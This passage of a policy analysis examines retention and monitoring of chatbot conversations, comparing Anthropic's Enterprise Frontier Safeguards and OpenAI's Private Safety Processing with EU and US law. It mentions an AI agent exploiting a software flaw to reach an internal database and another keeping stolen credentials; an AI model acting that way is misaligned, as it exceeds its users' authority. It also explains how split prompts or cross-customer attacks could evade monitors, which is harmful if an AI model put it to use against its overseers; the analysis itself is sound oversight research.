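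A real safety pool might attract litigants other than newspapers, which would find little of use in conversations about debt. If a client died after the chatbot discouraged her from calling a helpline, her family would have good reason to ask for the conversations, especially if a classifier had already picked out similar cases.

### Ways to limit later reuse

Protective orders restrict who can read evidence and what they can do with it, and a court can punish anyone who disobeys. But they help only after the text has left the pool, and courts can later release some of the evidence. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that messages from the newspapers' case became public in September 2026, though these were internal OpenAI emails and not users' chats.

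Deleting data sooner leaves less data for anyone to demand. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, that a company serious about privacy wouldn't collect so much. But a preservation order can suspend deletion. The 400 deployers produce 20 million conversations a month, so a pool with a 30-day limit would hold 20 million on the day of the order. After 136 days under an order like Wang's, it would hold about 110 million. A pool that stored only counts would have no conversations to hand over.

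Companies can also make it easier for a court to issue a narrow order. Law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* recommends that companies use systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. OpenAI's agreement with the newspapers relied on such distinctions. Making them requires a record of where each conversation in a pool came from, which also makes it easier to work out who wrote it.

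Access logs, which record who opened which conversation and why, are most useful for detecting misuse by the company's own staff. An auditor outside the product team could use them to find reviewers who use safety data for other work. The logs can't prevent court-ordered disclosure.

A law that bars other uses gives the most protection. Wang had asked OpenAI for a legal reason why it couldn't preserve the chats, and she ordered it to do so even though it cited privacy laws. OpenAI would have had a much better answer if Congress had made safety records privileged, as it did for hospitals' analyses of their errors. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lawsuit could require the company to produce users' most sensitive chats and called this "very screwed up" (Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

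Such a bar could also keep evidence from people a chatbot has harmed. A law for chatbots could treat the original conversation as the hospital act treats the medical record. It would protect the pooled copy and the assessor's analysis, but a client or her family could still obtain the original from the debt-advice firm if the firm had kept it.

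## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention for its most capable models. It wanted to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days to help it catch attackers, and many customers objected. Businesses had valued zero retention partly because a provider that stores no text has none to hand over in a lawsuit. By 1 September OpenAI and Anthropic had announced a compromise, the customer-held log. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, and the provider's automated monitor reads it there.

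### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

Since 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* has required customers' prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days as a condition of use, whichever platform they buy access through. The rule covers Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and their successors. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biology.

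Nothing changed for customers whose text Anthropic already kept. Customers with zero retention must turn storage on before Anthropic's API will accept their requests to Fable 5. They can do this in a single workspace (a separate area of their account) and keep zero retention in the others. A bank could therefore use Fable 5 on published reports and a weaker model, with zero retention, on its clients' files.

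In June, Anthropic justified keeping prompts on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By 1 September, it had also cited several months of attempted misuse, including fraud, cyberattacks and the theft of business customers' credentials, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Stolen credentials make the clearest case for storage. The only sign that a thief is using a bank's login is activity unusual for that bank, and nobody can recognize it without a record of the bank's normal activity.

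Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented them from copying or exporting text, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

By October Anthropic had reworded these promises. It now gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what can lead to human review, and no longer mentions the block on copying. The new terms also let it keep any flagged text for longer than 30 days, whereas the June terms allowed this only for safety investigations and legal requirements. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but its written promises to customers are weaker.

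### How the compromise came about

Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular" and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it presented as a way to keep offering zero retention.

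According to Anthropic, regulated companies objected that adding another firm that stores sensitive data means notifying all their customers, updating contracts and auditing the new storage. Many also operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so having reviewers at Anthropic was a problem even if they opened only flagged conversations.

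Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group for large financial institutions spent months working with Anthropic on the redesign. The work covered who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a human could look at the data.

The day after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas wrote on X that the company was developing a system to run on customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). OpenAI began rolling out its own system in phases on 22 September. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta.

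The 30-day requirement still applies by default after the September announcement, but EFS is another way for eligible customers to meet it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is therefore only partly right to describe the announcement as Anthropic backing away from its rule under customer pressure.

The interim arrangement was a bigger concession. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, though only weeks earlier it had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic may have judged these customers to be low-risk, and it did not extend the offer to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. But the exception shows that it was willing to go months without stored text from some large customers rather than lose their business.

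### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

When a customer with EFS sends a request to a covered model, automated filters still check that request in isolation. The prompt and output, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, then go into the customer's own cloud account. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit logs and can encrypt the data with its own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

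An automated monitor then scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic did not give the length of the window when it announced the system.

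If the monitor finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", unrelated to the structured argument of the same name. The alert contains no prompts or responses. The customer collects the alert from its own storage or through an API, and its staff investigate.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic employees may still read a customer's flagged conversations if the customer moves the data to its own cloud account but doesn't choose fully automated review.

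Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. EFS customers can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or use Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Those who manage their own keys also can't use the feature that forces the covered models to answer in a fixed format.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data stay within its environment. Support for Microsoft's cloud was planned but not yet available when the beta began.

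### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's main version, called ZDR with Private Safety Processing, also keeps the text in the customer's storage, but it appears to store much less. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, describes the process set out in OpenAI's implementation guide. The system logs an interaction only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

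The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI can't open the record with OpenAI's key alone, so the customer's system presumably has to authorise each reading by the monitor.

The monitor compares related interactions. In OpenAI's example, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation. In another, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an ordinary security worker, but together they may suggest an attack.

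When the monitor identifies a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a limited alert that does not include the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees only the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may choose to send OpenAI some of the text to support an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception because OpenAI must legally report them.

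OpenAI also has two arrangements under which it stores text itself. For particular models, it reserves the right to move customers with zero retention or modified abuse monitoring to either arrangement after telling them in writing.

Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it. In its August preview, OpenAI had described storing the data on its own servers with encryption keys that the customer controls. Its data-controls guide doesn't specify who holds the keys under Private Retention and refers customers to a technical white paper.

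Safety Retention gives customers the least privacy. OpenAI can impose it on a customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read the flagged content.

| Arrangement | Text stored | Where | Who at the provider or cloud company can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs | With Anthropic, or with AWS or Google on some routes | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases |
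| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Prompts and outputs in the monitored traffic | Customer's cloud account | Automated systems only |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Interactions that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Customer's cloud account | Automated systems only |
| Private Retention | Flagged content, plus a sample | OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated systems, and people if the law requires it |
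| Safety Retention | Flagged content | With OpenAI | Automated systems and human reviewers |

### Whether this is still zero retention

Critics object to the name. Convective considers OpenAI's design careful but says "the retention moved into a bucket you own". *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, by MindStudio, which sells AI software, similarly complains that under EFS, customers store the data but Anthropic still reads it.

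The companies answer that zero retention has always described what the provider keeps. Anthropic's documentation says that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. Wells Fargo, which helped design the system, says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

If each customer stores its own prompts, a thief who broke into the provider's systems would not find every customer's prompts in one place. The customer can also see who opened its records. A newspaper suing the provider might have to seek the text from hundreds of separate companies, though it could argue that the provider controls any text its software can read. Courts have not yet tested that argument for these systems.

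But the name would mislead the debt-advice firm's clients. If the firm told a client that its AI supplier had zero retention, she would probably assume that no copy of her message remained once the model had answered. Under ordinary zero retention, that might have been true, if the firm kept no log of its own. Under either new system, a copy may exist for weeks, and a hacker or someone suing the firm could try to get it.

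Even the narrower promise about the provider has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ordinary zero retention. According to its current documentation, it may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR". This two-year exception is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account of EFS, in which no copy stays with Anthropic and none of its staff can read the text. It may apply only to the older form of zero retention, but the documentation doesn't say so.

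In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia compared OpenAI's preview with Anthropic's original rule. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He argued that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that OpenAI's design still requires investigation but moves that work to the customer.

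A large bank with a security department will be able to manage that work, but a small debt-advice firm may have nobody who can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

### Attacks inside one customer's accounts

Both systems should help most with attacks that pass through a single customer. The monitor can compare a user's requests over several days, or look for the same attack across several of the customer's accounts. Pogorelec mentions a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations, but the attackers needn't have used a different customer's account for each one, so the case mainly supports monitoring across sessions.

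OpenAI's method may miss attacks split across several prompts, because the monitor can only connect prompts that are in the log. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 prompts, each so ordinary that the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling policy stores 5% of traffic. The log would contain one of the 20 prompts on average, and the chance that it contained at least two would be only about 26%.

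The result would be very different if the first classifier were sensitive enough to refer half the prompts, because the log would then contain about ten of them. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give the sampling rate or the classifier's threshold. Anthropic's approach seems to avoid this problem by keeping all the traffic in the window, but it stores far more text from innocent users.

Both designs are weaker when the customer is the attacker. A criminal company could ignore alerts sent to its own staff and might tamper with records in its own storage. OpenAI would still receive the category and severity, so it could close the account. Anthropic said in its announcement of EFS that flags go directly to the customer, but did not say whether it also receives a copy. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which may keep out most obvious criminals but does not protect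 against a dishonest employee who reviews alerts at a legitimate firm.

### Attacks spread across different customers

Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts. Neither company states in its announcement whether its monitor compares content from different customers. Both descriptions would also fit a monitor that compares only accounts belonging to the same customer.

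This is the largest open question about the two designs. An attacker who has stolen credentials from 30 of the 400 deployers could send a few prompts through each. Those few prompts may look harmless to a monitor confined to one deployer's log, but a monitor that could compare all 30 logs might detect prompts about the same target in nearly the same words.

Safety signals alone would not fill this gap. Suppose monitors at three of the 30 deployers each raise a low-severity alert about cyberattacks, and the 400 deployers together normally produce 100 such alerts a month. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10, so three extra alerts would not stand out. To connect them, the provider would need a detail they shared, such as the target's web address or the attacker's internet address.

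OpenAI's index might make such connections possible, depending on what it contains. A provider could also compare scrambled versions of addresses without seeing the surrounding text, although an address can identify a person or reveal a business secret. If neither worked, a deployer that confirmed an attack could warn the others under the US cybersecurity act, which already lets companies share that kind of indicator.

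Comparing customers is even harder because Claude is sold through several clouds. When Amazon runs the monitor for Bedrock customers and Google runs it for customers who use Claude on Google's cloud, neither company can compare its customers with the other's unless the two agree to exchange results.

### What alerts would reveal about the debt-advice chatbot

In the hypothetical, the update raised the number of harmful conversations from 400 a month to 800. The provider's alerts would probably not change, because both companies built their systems mainly to catch attackers and agents that go beyond their instructions. The categories Anthropic has named don't cover bad advice to an innocent user.

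The 30-day rule may not apply. It covers only Anthropic's most capable models, and a budgeting chatbot could easily run on a cheaper one.

Now suppose that the provider added a category called "discouraged from seeking help", and that its monitor checked every conversation with the same classifier as before. It would produce 2,400 alerts in a normal month, of which 2,000 were false, and 2,800 after the update. The provider could see the increase, but the alerts would answer only some of its other questions:

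| What the provider wants to know | Could category and severity alerts tell it? |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts each month | Yes |
| Alerts per 100,000 requests | Yes, with its own traffic figures |
| Which customers are affected | Yes, if it stores the customer's identity with each alert |
| How many alerts are correct | Only if customers report what they find |
| Whether ten alerts concern one person | No, unless the alert includes a user code |
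| What the model got wrong | No |
| Whether it is causing a harm nobody has defined | No |

The provider also couldn't tell from these totals whether the model had become more harmful or the classifier less accurate. Customers could settle this without sending any text by reviewing 300 alerts from each month, fewer than one per firm, and reporting only whether each was correct. They would confirm about 50 alerts from the month before the update. From the month after it, they would confirm about 86 if harm had doubled, or about 43 if harm was unchanged and the classifier had made 400 more mistakes. That gap is large enough to distinguish the two explanations, provided that the firms judge the alerts in the same way.

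OpenAI's random sample would not be a good substitute for a classifier that checks every conversation. A 1% sample of the 20 million conversations would contain about four harmful ones before the update and eight after, a rise of only two standard deviations. The sample would be more useful for finding harms that nobody had thought to look for, but someone would have to read it, and under these arrangements only the customer's staff could.

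EFS and Private Safety Processing already come close to running one classifier on text that stays with each firm, but only to find attacks. To extend them to other harms, a provider would need a suitable category and each customer's agreement to the new purpose. It could then use secure aggregation to collect monthly totals with added noise instead of individual alerts. Neither company announced such a plan when it introduced its system. An outside assessor gets nothing from either system unless a company chooses to share its results.

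### Missing error rates

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, nor does Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta. Anthropic calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art", but customers can't check that without a test.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose 20 of the month's 20 million conversations belong to attacks, and the monitor catches 18 of them:

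| False-alarm rate | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are real | False alerts for each deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 2,000 | 0.9% | 5 a month |
| 1 in 1 million conversations | 20 | 47% | 1 every 20 months |

At the higher rate, a small firm would soon ignore its alerts. OpenAI would have a different problem, because it may act against an account based on a category and severity. A security company that tests its clients' defences could look just like an attacker, and to prove otherwise it would have to hand over some of the text that zero retention was meant to protect.

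The companies could measure the monitor's accuracy without publishing any customer's data. They could plant simulated attacks in test accounts, splitting them across sessions and customers, and report how many the monitor found. Volunteer customers could report what share of their alerts were false. Gogia considers verification the hard part, since the security industry has worked with derived signals for decades.

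### Who is the controller

The debt-advice firm remains a controller of its clients' conversations, including the copy it now stores for safety monitoring, though there may be other controllers. It has to answer clients who ask for erasure, and OpenAI's ban on early deletion could conflict with their requests. The GDPR requires the firm to respond without undue delay, normally within a month. Many records would expire at about the time the response was due, but a client with a right to erasure doesn't have to wait for them to expire.

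Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its own API, for Claude on Microsoft's cloud, and for the versions of Claude that it manages on Amazon's and Google's clouds. For Amazon's Bedrock and the Google-managed version, it names the cloud company as the processor. Google's cloud therefore has two versions of Claude with different processors, which may explain the conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic receives the text.

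The best argument for treating the provider as only a processor when it runs the monitor is that it does so for the customer's benefit. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen its credentials, and the alerts go to the bank, whose employees decide what to do. The argument is strongest for EFS with all three options on.

On the other side, customers can't use Anthropic's covered models without accepting some form of monitoring. The provider also decides what the monitor looks for, and OpenAI uses the resulting signals to enforce its own policies. The provider could still be a controller even though its staff never see the text, since the EDPB's draft guidelines don't require access to the data.

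OpenAI is therefore probably a controller when it acts against an account using a signal that relates to an identifiable person. A signal linked to a particular employee's login would be personal data, but one about a large company as a whole usually would not. A provider that used the monitor for its own comparison of all 400 deployers would also be a controller, even if it received only totals.

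The customer-held systems also make it harder for Anthropic's original rule to pass the necessity step of the legitimate-interests test, because Anthropic says that EFS combines the privacy of zero retention with effective detection. If so, Anthropic will have difficulty showing that it needs to hold the text of customers who can use EFS. Its case is stronger for small firms that have no cloud storage of their own and no one to review the alerts.

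## Proposed changes to the law and a possible safety exception

EU lawmakers are negotiating changes to several of the GDPR rules that restrict pooling. The changes would make some pools easier to justify, but none of them is a safety exception like those in aviation and medicine. A few other laws already allow access to private data for narrow purposes, such as reporting images of child sexual abuse. These laws are more useful models for an exception that covers AI.

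### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and rules on cookies, data sharing and cyber incidents. (The separate Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, is already law.) The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the revised text gave trade secrets stronger protection, which Germany had demanded. Germany still voted against the text, as did Austria and Estonia.

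The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators are far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

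A draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the Commission's proposed relaxations, according to *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026). The joint draft report that followed in late June kept most of that committee's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The joint draft left some issues open because the political groups disagree. Parliament could still move closer to the Commission, since Salla's party is the largest group in Parliament. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb graded more than 1,000 of the amendments and found that her party had done the most to weaken users' rights.

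| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council | Parliament so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify anyone | No change | No position; Kaljurand opposes any change |
| Pseudonymised data | The Commission would set criteria for when they stop being personal | Not personal for a third party that can't identify anyone | No position |
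| Reuse for research | Always compatible with the original purpose, under a broad definition of research | February draft restates the existing rule | No position |
| Legitimate interests for AI | Available for developing and operating AI | Available, with safeguards and a right to object | No position |

### Coded logs

The provider might send a month of coded conversations to an independent safety institute. Under the Commission's wording, which a working document of the Council of the EU (2026) reproduces, the logs would not be personal data for the institute if it had no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. The EU's Court of Justice had already said something close to this in *EDPS v SRB*, so the institute would mainly gain legal certainty rather than new freedom. Full conversations would probably still be personal data, as they are now.

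The data protection regulators objected to this change, and the EDPS warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council left the definition unchanged but brought back part of the idea in a new Article 25a. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the text, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If the third party passed the data to someone who can identify those people, it would be processing personal data.

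Under the rule on passing data on, an institute that pooled logs and kept them to itself might stay outside the GDPR, but one that shared them with twenty universities would have to consider whether any of those universities could recognise a client. The Commission's version was looser, because data would not become personal for the sender merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

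Processors would always remain under the GDPR, as they do in the EDPB's draft guidelines, so Article 25a would not help a provider that only processes data on its customers' behalf.

The Commission had also wanted the power to set the criteria itself, under a proposed Article 41a, but the Council gave the EDPB the job of explaining how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that this is a bigger loss than the abandoned definition because it leaves interpretation to a regulator the post considers too strict. Assessors who hope to treat chat logs as anonymous have some reason to agree, because the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymity leave little room for treating free text that way, and its next guidance will probably be similar.

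CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a privacy think tank, makes a more general case for judging identifiability from each holder's position. It argues that a very broad definition of personal data diverts compliance staff and money to data that pose little risk. The argument is persuasive for a table of monthly counts, which a firm's lawyers might otherwise spend weeks reviewing, but much less so for full conversations about debt and medication.

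Germany wanted to go further and exempt some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" processors. Ströbele Romero reports that observers think this is unrealistic. The exemption would probably not help with the debt-advice firm's logs, since records of clients' debts and health are hard to describe as low-risk.

### Research as a compatible use

The GDPR already treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if they follow its safeguards. The Commission's proposal would state that no further compatibility test applies. It would also define research to include technological development and allow it to have a commercial aim. The provider's comparison of the months before and after an update would easily fit that definition. The weekly dashboard for product managers could possibly qualify too, although it does poorly on the EDPB's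 six signs of genuine research.

In a February draft, the Council of the EU (2026) also accepts research in industry, including at small companies, but says it should be reliable, honest, respectful and verifiable. A dashboard that only company staff saw would be unlikely to count as verifiable.

Critics object most to the breadth of the proposed changes. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* lists the new definition of research among changes that would favour the largest, mostly non-European companies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the proposals together would let a company present almost any reuse of data as research or AI development, while making it harder for people to learn what had happened to their data. Companies would find "safety research" an especially attractive label because few people want to oppose it.

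Under the Commission's version, an assessor would still need a legal basis and an exception for health details, and the firm's confidentiality promises would still apply.

### Whether "operating" AI includes monitoring it

The most disputed change is the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The Council opposed it in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. However, Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, found similar language in a draft dated 21 May. The Council's October position includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis.

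The article does not appear to have been written with safety monitoring in mind. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes the Commission's version as covering training, testing and validation. On that reading, the article would cover using old conversations to test the next model but might not cover monitoring the current one. The industry group EAIF (2026) refers to "development and operation", which is closer to the text the Council adopted.

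"Operation" ought to include checking that a system works while people are using it, just as running a lift includes inspecting its cables. The debt-advice firm operates its chatbot, so it could rely on the article when it looks for bad advice in its own logs. The provider operates the model that answers the prompts, and it could reasonably argue that comparing error rates across its customers is part of operating that model or developing the next version.

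An outside assessor, such as a safety institute that counts harm in other companies' products, is in a weaker position because it neither develops nor operates those products. It could argue that it works in the context of someone else's operation, or it could rely on ordinary legitimate interests, as it can today. The change would therefore help the companies that already hold the data more than it would help outside assessors.

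Health details would remain a problem even for the provider. According to Cornelißen, the Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in training material incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. An assessor who searches for distressed clients is looking for health details on purpose and needs the conversations as evidence, but the rule would require deleting them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft that would have excluded data collected through prompts altogether, at least for AI development.

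### The dispute over Article 88bis

Supporters say the article would settle a legal dispute that makes companies cautious. AI developers already rely on legitimate interests for training, but lawyers disagree about when this is allowed. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, says express wording would reduce reliance on consent, which it calls barely workable in practice. Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Legal uncertainty may also hold back safety work. A company's lawyers may veto a study of old conversations if they can't tell whether it is legal, and no one outside the company will know it was blocked.

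In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's chairman, Max Schrems, calls the article "digital expropriation". noyb reads it as automatically legalizing any processing "in the context of AI", including the use of decades-old chats and social media posts and of data about people who were never an AI company's customers. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to put safeguards in place, but noyb replies that both already apply.

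noyb is right about those safeguards. Its claim that the processing would be automatically lawful goes further than the text seems to. The article refers to the existing legal basis in Article 6, and Cornelißen concludes that the balance against people's interests stays. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis, though a shaky one. But courts and regulators might take a special article on AI as a sign that these interests should usually win, and noyb's warning is most plausible as a prediction about that.

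If the balancing test survives, a careful safety study would gain very little from the proposed article. The article would mainly confirm that the company's interest is legitimate, and an interest in measuring whether a chatbot harms distressed people should already pass that step. A company that wanted to keep every conversation for unspecified safety purposes would gain more, because its case is weak under current law if it can't state its interest precisely.

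Ströbele Romero reports that some governments also objected. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and then anonymise the data. That condition would suit a pool of counts quite well, because the firm would have to explain only why it ran the classifier, and the assessor would never receive any conversations.

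### Exceptions for child abuse material

Other lawmakers have dealt with a similar conflict by writing rules for one specific kind of harm. US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and to preserve the reported content for a year. A contract can't waive that duty, which is why OpenAI makes an exception for such images even under zero data retention. The law protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports but doesn't require them to search for the material.

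This duty does not require pooling data, because a single image is serious enough to report. A single reply that discourages a client from calling a helpline, however, might be badly worded by chance, and only counting such replies can show that the model has a fault.

The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications would have stopped message services from scanning for child sexual abuse material, so in 2021 lawmakers suspended those rules for that purpose alone. Companies had to use the least intrusive technology available, delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months, and publish yearly figures that included their error rates.

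The regulation was written for messages between people, not for chatbots, and most safety classifiers would fail one of its conditions. Software could scan text for patterns that pointed to abuse, but it must not be able to work out the substance of the conversation. A classifier has to work out the substance of a model's replies to tell whether the model discouraged someone from seeking help.

Lawmakers first gave this exception three years and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed another extension in December 2025. A month before the deadline, Parliament's civil liberties committee voted against the new extension by 38 to 28, with three abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). An end date gives opponents a real chance to stop a scheme, but companies that depend on the scheme may not know until the last few weeks whether they can continue.

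### Laws that give access to researchers and public bodies

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to giving outside assessors a right to data. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. These services must give approved researchers the data needed to study systemic risks. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. If a request would expose trade secrets, the service can ask the regulator to change it, but it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs.

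Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it or if it is part of a designated service, as Grok arguably is on X. ChatGPT's search feature is an obvious candidate for designation, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. But designating it would extend Article 40 only to OpenAI's consumer service. The 400 deployers' chatbots are separate products with far fewer users, and the provider does not act as a platform when it answers their prompts.

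The UK took a different approach in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lists "recognised legitimate interests". A controller relying on one of these doesn't have to weigh it against the interests of the people whose data it processes, though the processing must still be necessary. The list covers national security, emergencies, crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and disclosures to a body that asks for data it needs for a public task.

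The entry for preventing crime would cover the search for an extortion gang. The list doesn't mention measuring bad advice, but the entry for public tasks might allow it. If the law gave the UK government's AI Security Institute a suitable task and the institute asked British deployers for monthly counts, they could answer without a balancing test. They could also refuse, because the list permits sharing but doesn't require it. Health details and confidentiality clauses would raise the same problems as in the EU. Ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval, so the UK could recognise an interest in AI safety without passing a new act.

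Three American states require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Developers may black out trade secrets in the published version, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

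Neither law covers routine usage data. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that discourages 800 people a month, one at a time across 400 products, doesn't fit that definition. The state will publish anonymised, combined information from the incident reports it receives, but these will cover only incidents that companies chose to classify as critical.

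Illinois's SB 315 may come slightly closer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might ask to see a company's usage data to check whether its monitoring works as described, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to combine records from several companies.

### Published proposals for AI

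The best-known proposal for a "safe harbour" in AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), argues that companies should promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Such researchers write their own prompts, so the promise would help them find out what a model can do but would not give them access to other people's conversations.

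The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. The centre would not change what privacy law and contracts allow companies to share.

Michael Daniel suggests that Congress add AI threats, such as distillation attacks, to the 2015 cybersecurity act. His suggestion is stronger as a proposal for sharing data because it would build on legal permissions that companies already use. The table compares it with the Council's Article 88bis and with a hypothetical law for counting harm that combines features of the older schemes.

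| Part | Cybersecurity act with AI threats added | Council's Article 88bis | A possible law for counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting systems from attack | Developing and operating AI | Measuring named harms in widely used models |
| Recipient | Other companies or Homeland Security | None named | An independent body that can't punish deployers |
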